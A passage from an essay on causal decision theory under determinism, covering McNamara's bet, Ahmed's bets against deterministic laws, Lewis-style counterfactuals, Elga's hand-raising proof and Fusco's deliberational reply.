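The initial state can depend on the agent's policy even if nobody has predicted anything. Armstrong's deterministic redescription of the world puts every chance event into the initial state but leaves the agent's policy outside. If the agent is itself part of a deterministic world, however, the complete initial state and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, including the agent's policy and choices.

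McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes a bet that is awkward for causal theory. You win $1 if the past and the laws of nature determine that you accept the bet, and lose $1 if they don't. If you are certain of determinism, you are certain to win $1 if you accept. But you can't affect the past or the laws. If you hold both fixed and think there is a 30% chance that they determine you to accept, you expect 0.3 − 0.7 = −$0.40 from accepting, so you decline.

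A causal theorist can object that we can't hold both fixed while supposing that you act differently. The usual view, due to David Lewis, is that the past would have been the same until shortly before your choice, when a small event would have violated the actual laws. But this view causes trouble in another bet, devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You can choose a ticket that pays $1 if a certain set of deterministic laws is true, or one that pays $1 if the set is false, and you are almost certain that it is true. Suppose it is true, and you choose the first ticket and win. On Lewis's view, if you had chosen the second ticket, the set would have been false, and you would still have won. The second ticket is therefore at least as good as the first, so causal theory permits you to bet against laws you are almost certain are true.

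McNamara replies that what would have happened depends on the context in which we ask. If Fred steps back from the edge of a roof, you might say that he would have died had he jumped, since there was no net below. A friend who knows that Fred isn't suicidal might say that he would have lived, because he would have jumped only if there had been a net. Both claims seem right, but you and your friend hold different facts fixed. McNamara argues that the usual causal theory takes too little account of such differences, and that a version that accounts for them gives the right answers to Ahmed's bets. Such a theory is useful only if it fixes the context independently of which answer we want.

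Other philosophers change what we hold fixed. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes an account on which, if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would not have been different and the laws would not have been violated. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory and that Ahmed's cases support evidential decision theory. He proposes judging an act by possible worlds that match the actual one in the facts that the decision doesn't causally affect.

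The philosopher Adam Elga turned the difficulty into a proof, which Fusco sets out and answers. Let D be a deterministic theory of which you are confident, and let H be the claim that the initial conditions were such that, if D is true, you raise your hand. You face two separate problems:

| | If you raise your hand | If you don't |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | A prize if D is true | The same prize if D is false |
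| Second problem | $1,000,000 if H is true | $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 |

It seems right to raise your hand in the first problem. The second is a version of Newcomb's problem, so a causal theorist keeps her hand down. P_R stands for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P_N for those on the supposition that you don't. Raising your hand is better in the first problem only if P_R(D) is greater than P_N(not D). Keeping it down is better in the second for any bonus, however small, only if P_R(H) is no greater than P_N(H).

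But if D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true, so P_R(D) is at most P_R(H). If H is true and you don't raise your hand, D must be false, so P_N(H) is at most P_N(not D). Together these give

P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H) ≤ P_N(H) ≤ P_N(not D) < P_R(D)

which is impossible. No single set of probabilities justifies both choices, whichever method of supposition we use.

Fusco accepts the algebra but denies that the two problems must involve the same probabilities. She draws a comparison with a case in which Death has an appointment book, written weeks ago, that almost certainly names whichever of two cities you will visit. The more you lean towards Aleppo, the more confident you become that the book names Aleppo, and the better Damascus looks. So your beliefs about the book change as you deliberate, and your deliberation depends on what you stand to gain. Likewise, someone who learns that she can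 get a bonus by keeping her hand down becomes more confident that she will do so, and therefore that H is false. In the first problem, she has no such reason to become more confident that H is false. The chain of inequalities then combines probabilities from two different states of mind, and the contradiction doesn't follow.

This answers Elga's proof, but the same process can go wrong in McNamara's simple bet. If you hold the past and the laws fixed, accepting is worth 2c − 1 dollars, where c is your probability that they determine you to accept. If c starts above 1/2, you lean towards accepting, which raises c and makes accepting look even better. If c starts below 1/2, you lean towards declining, which lowers c until you are sure that accepting would lose you a dollar. You then decline the bet, even though nobody who accepts it can lose.
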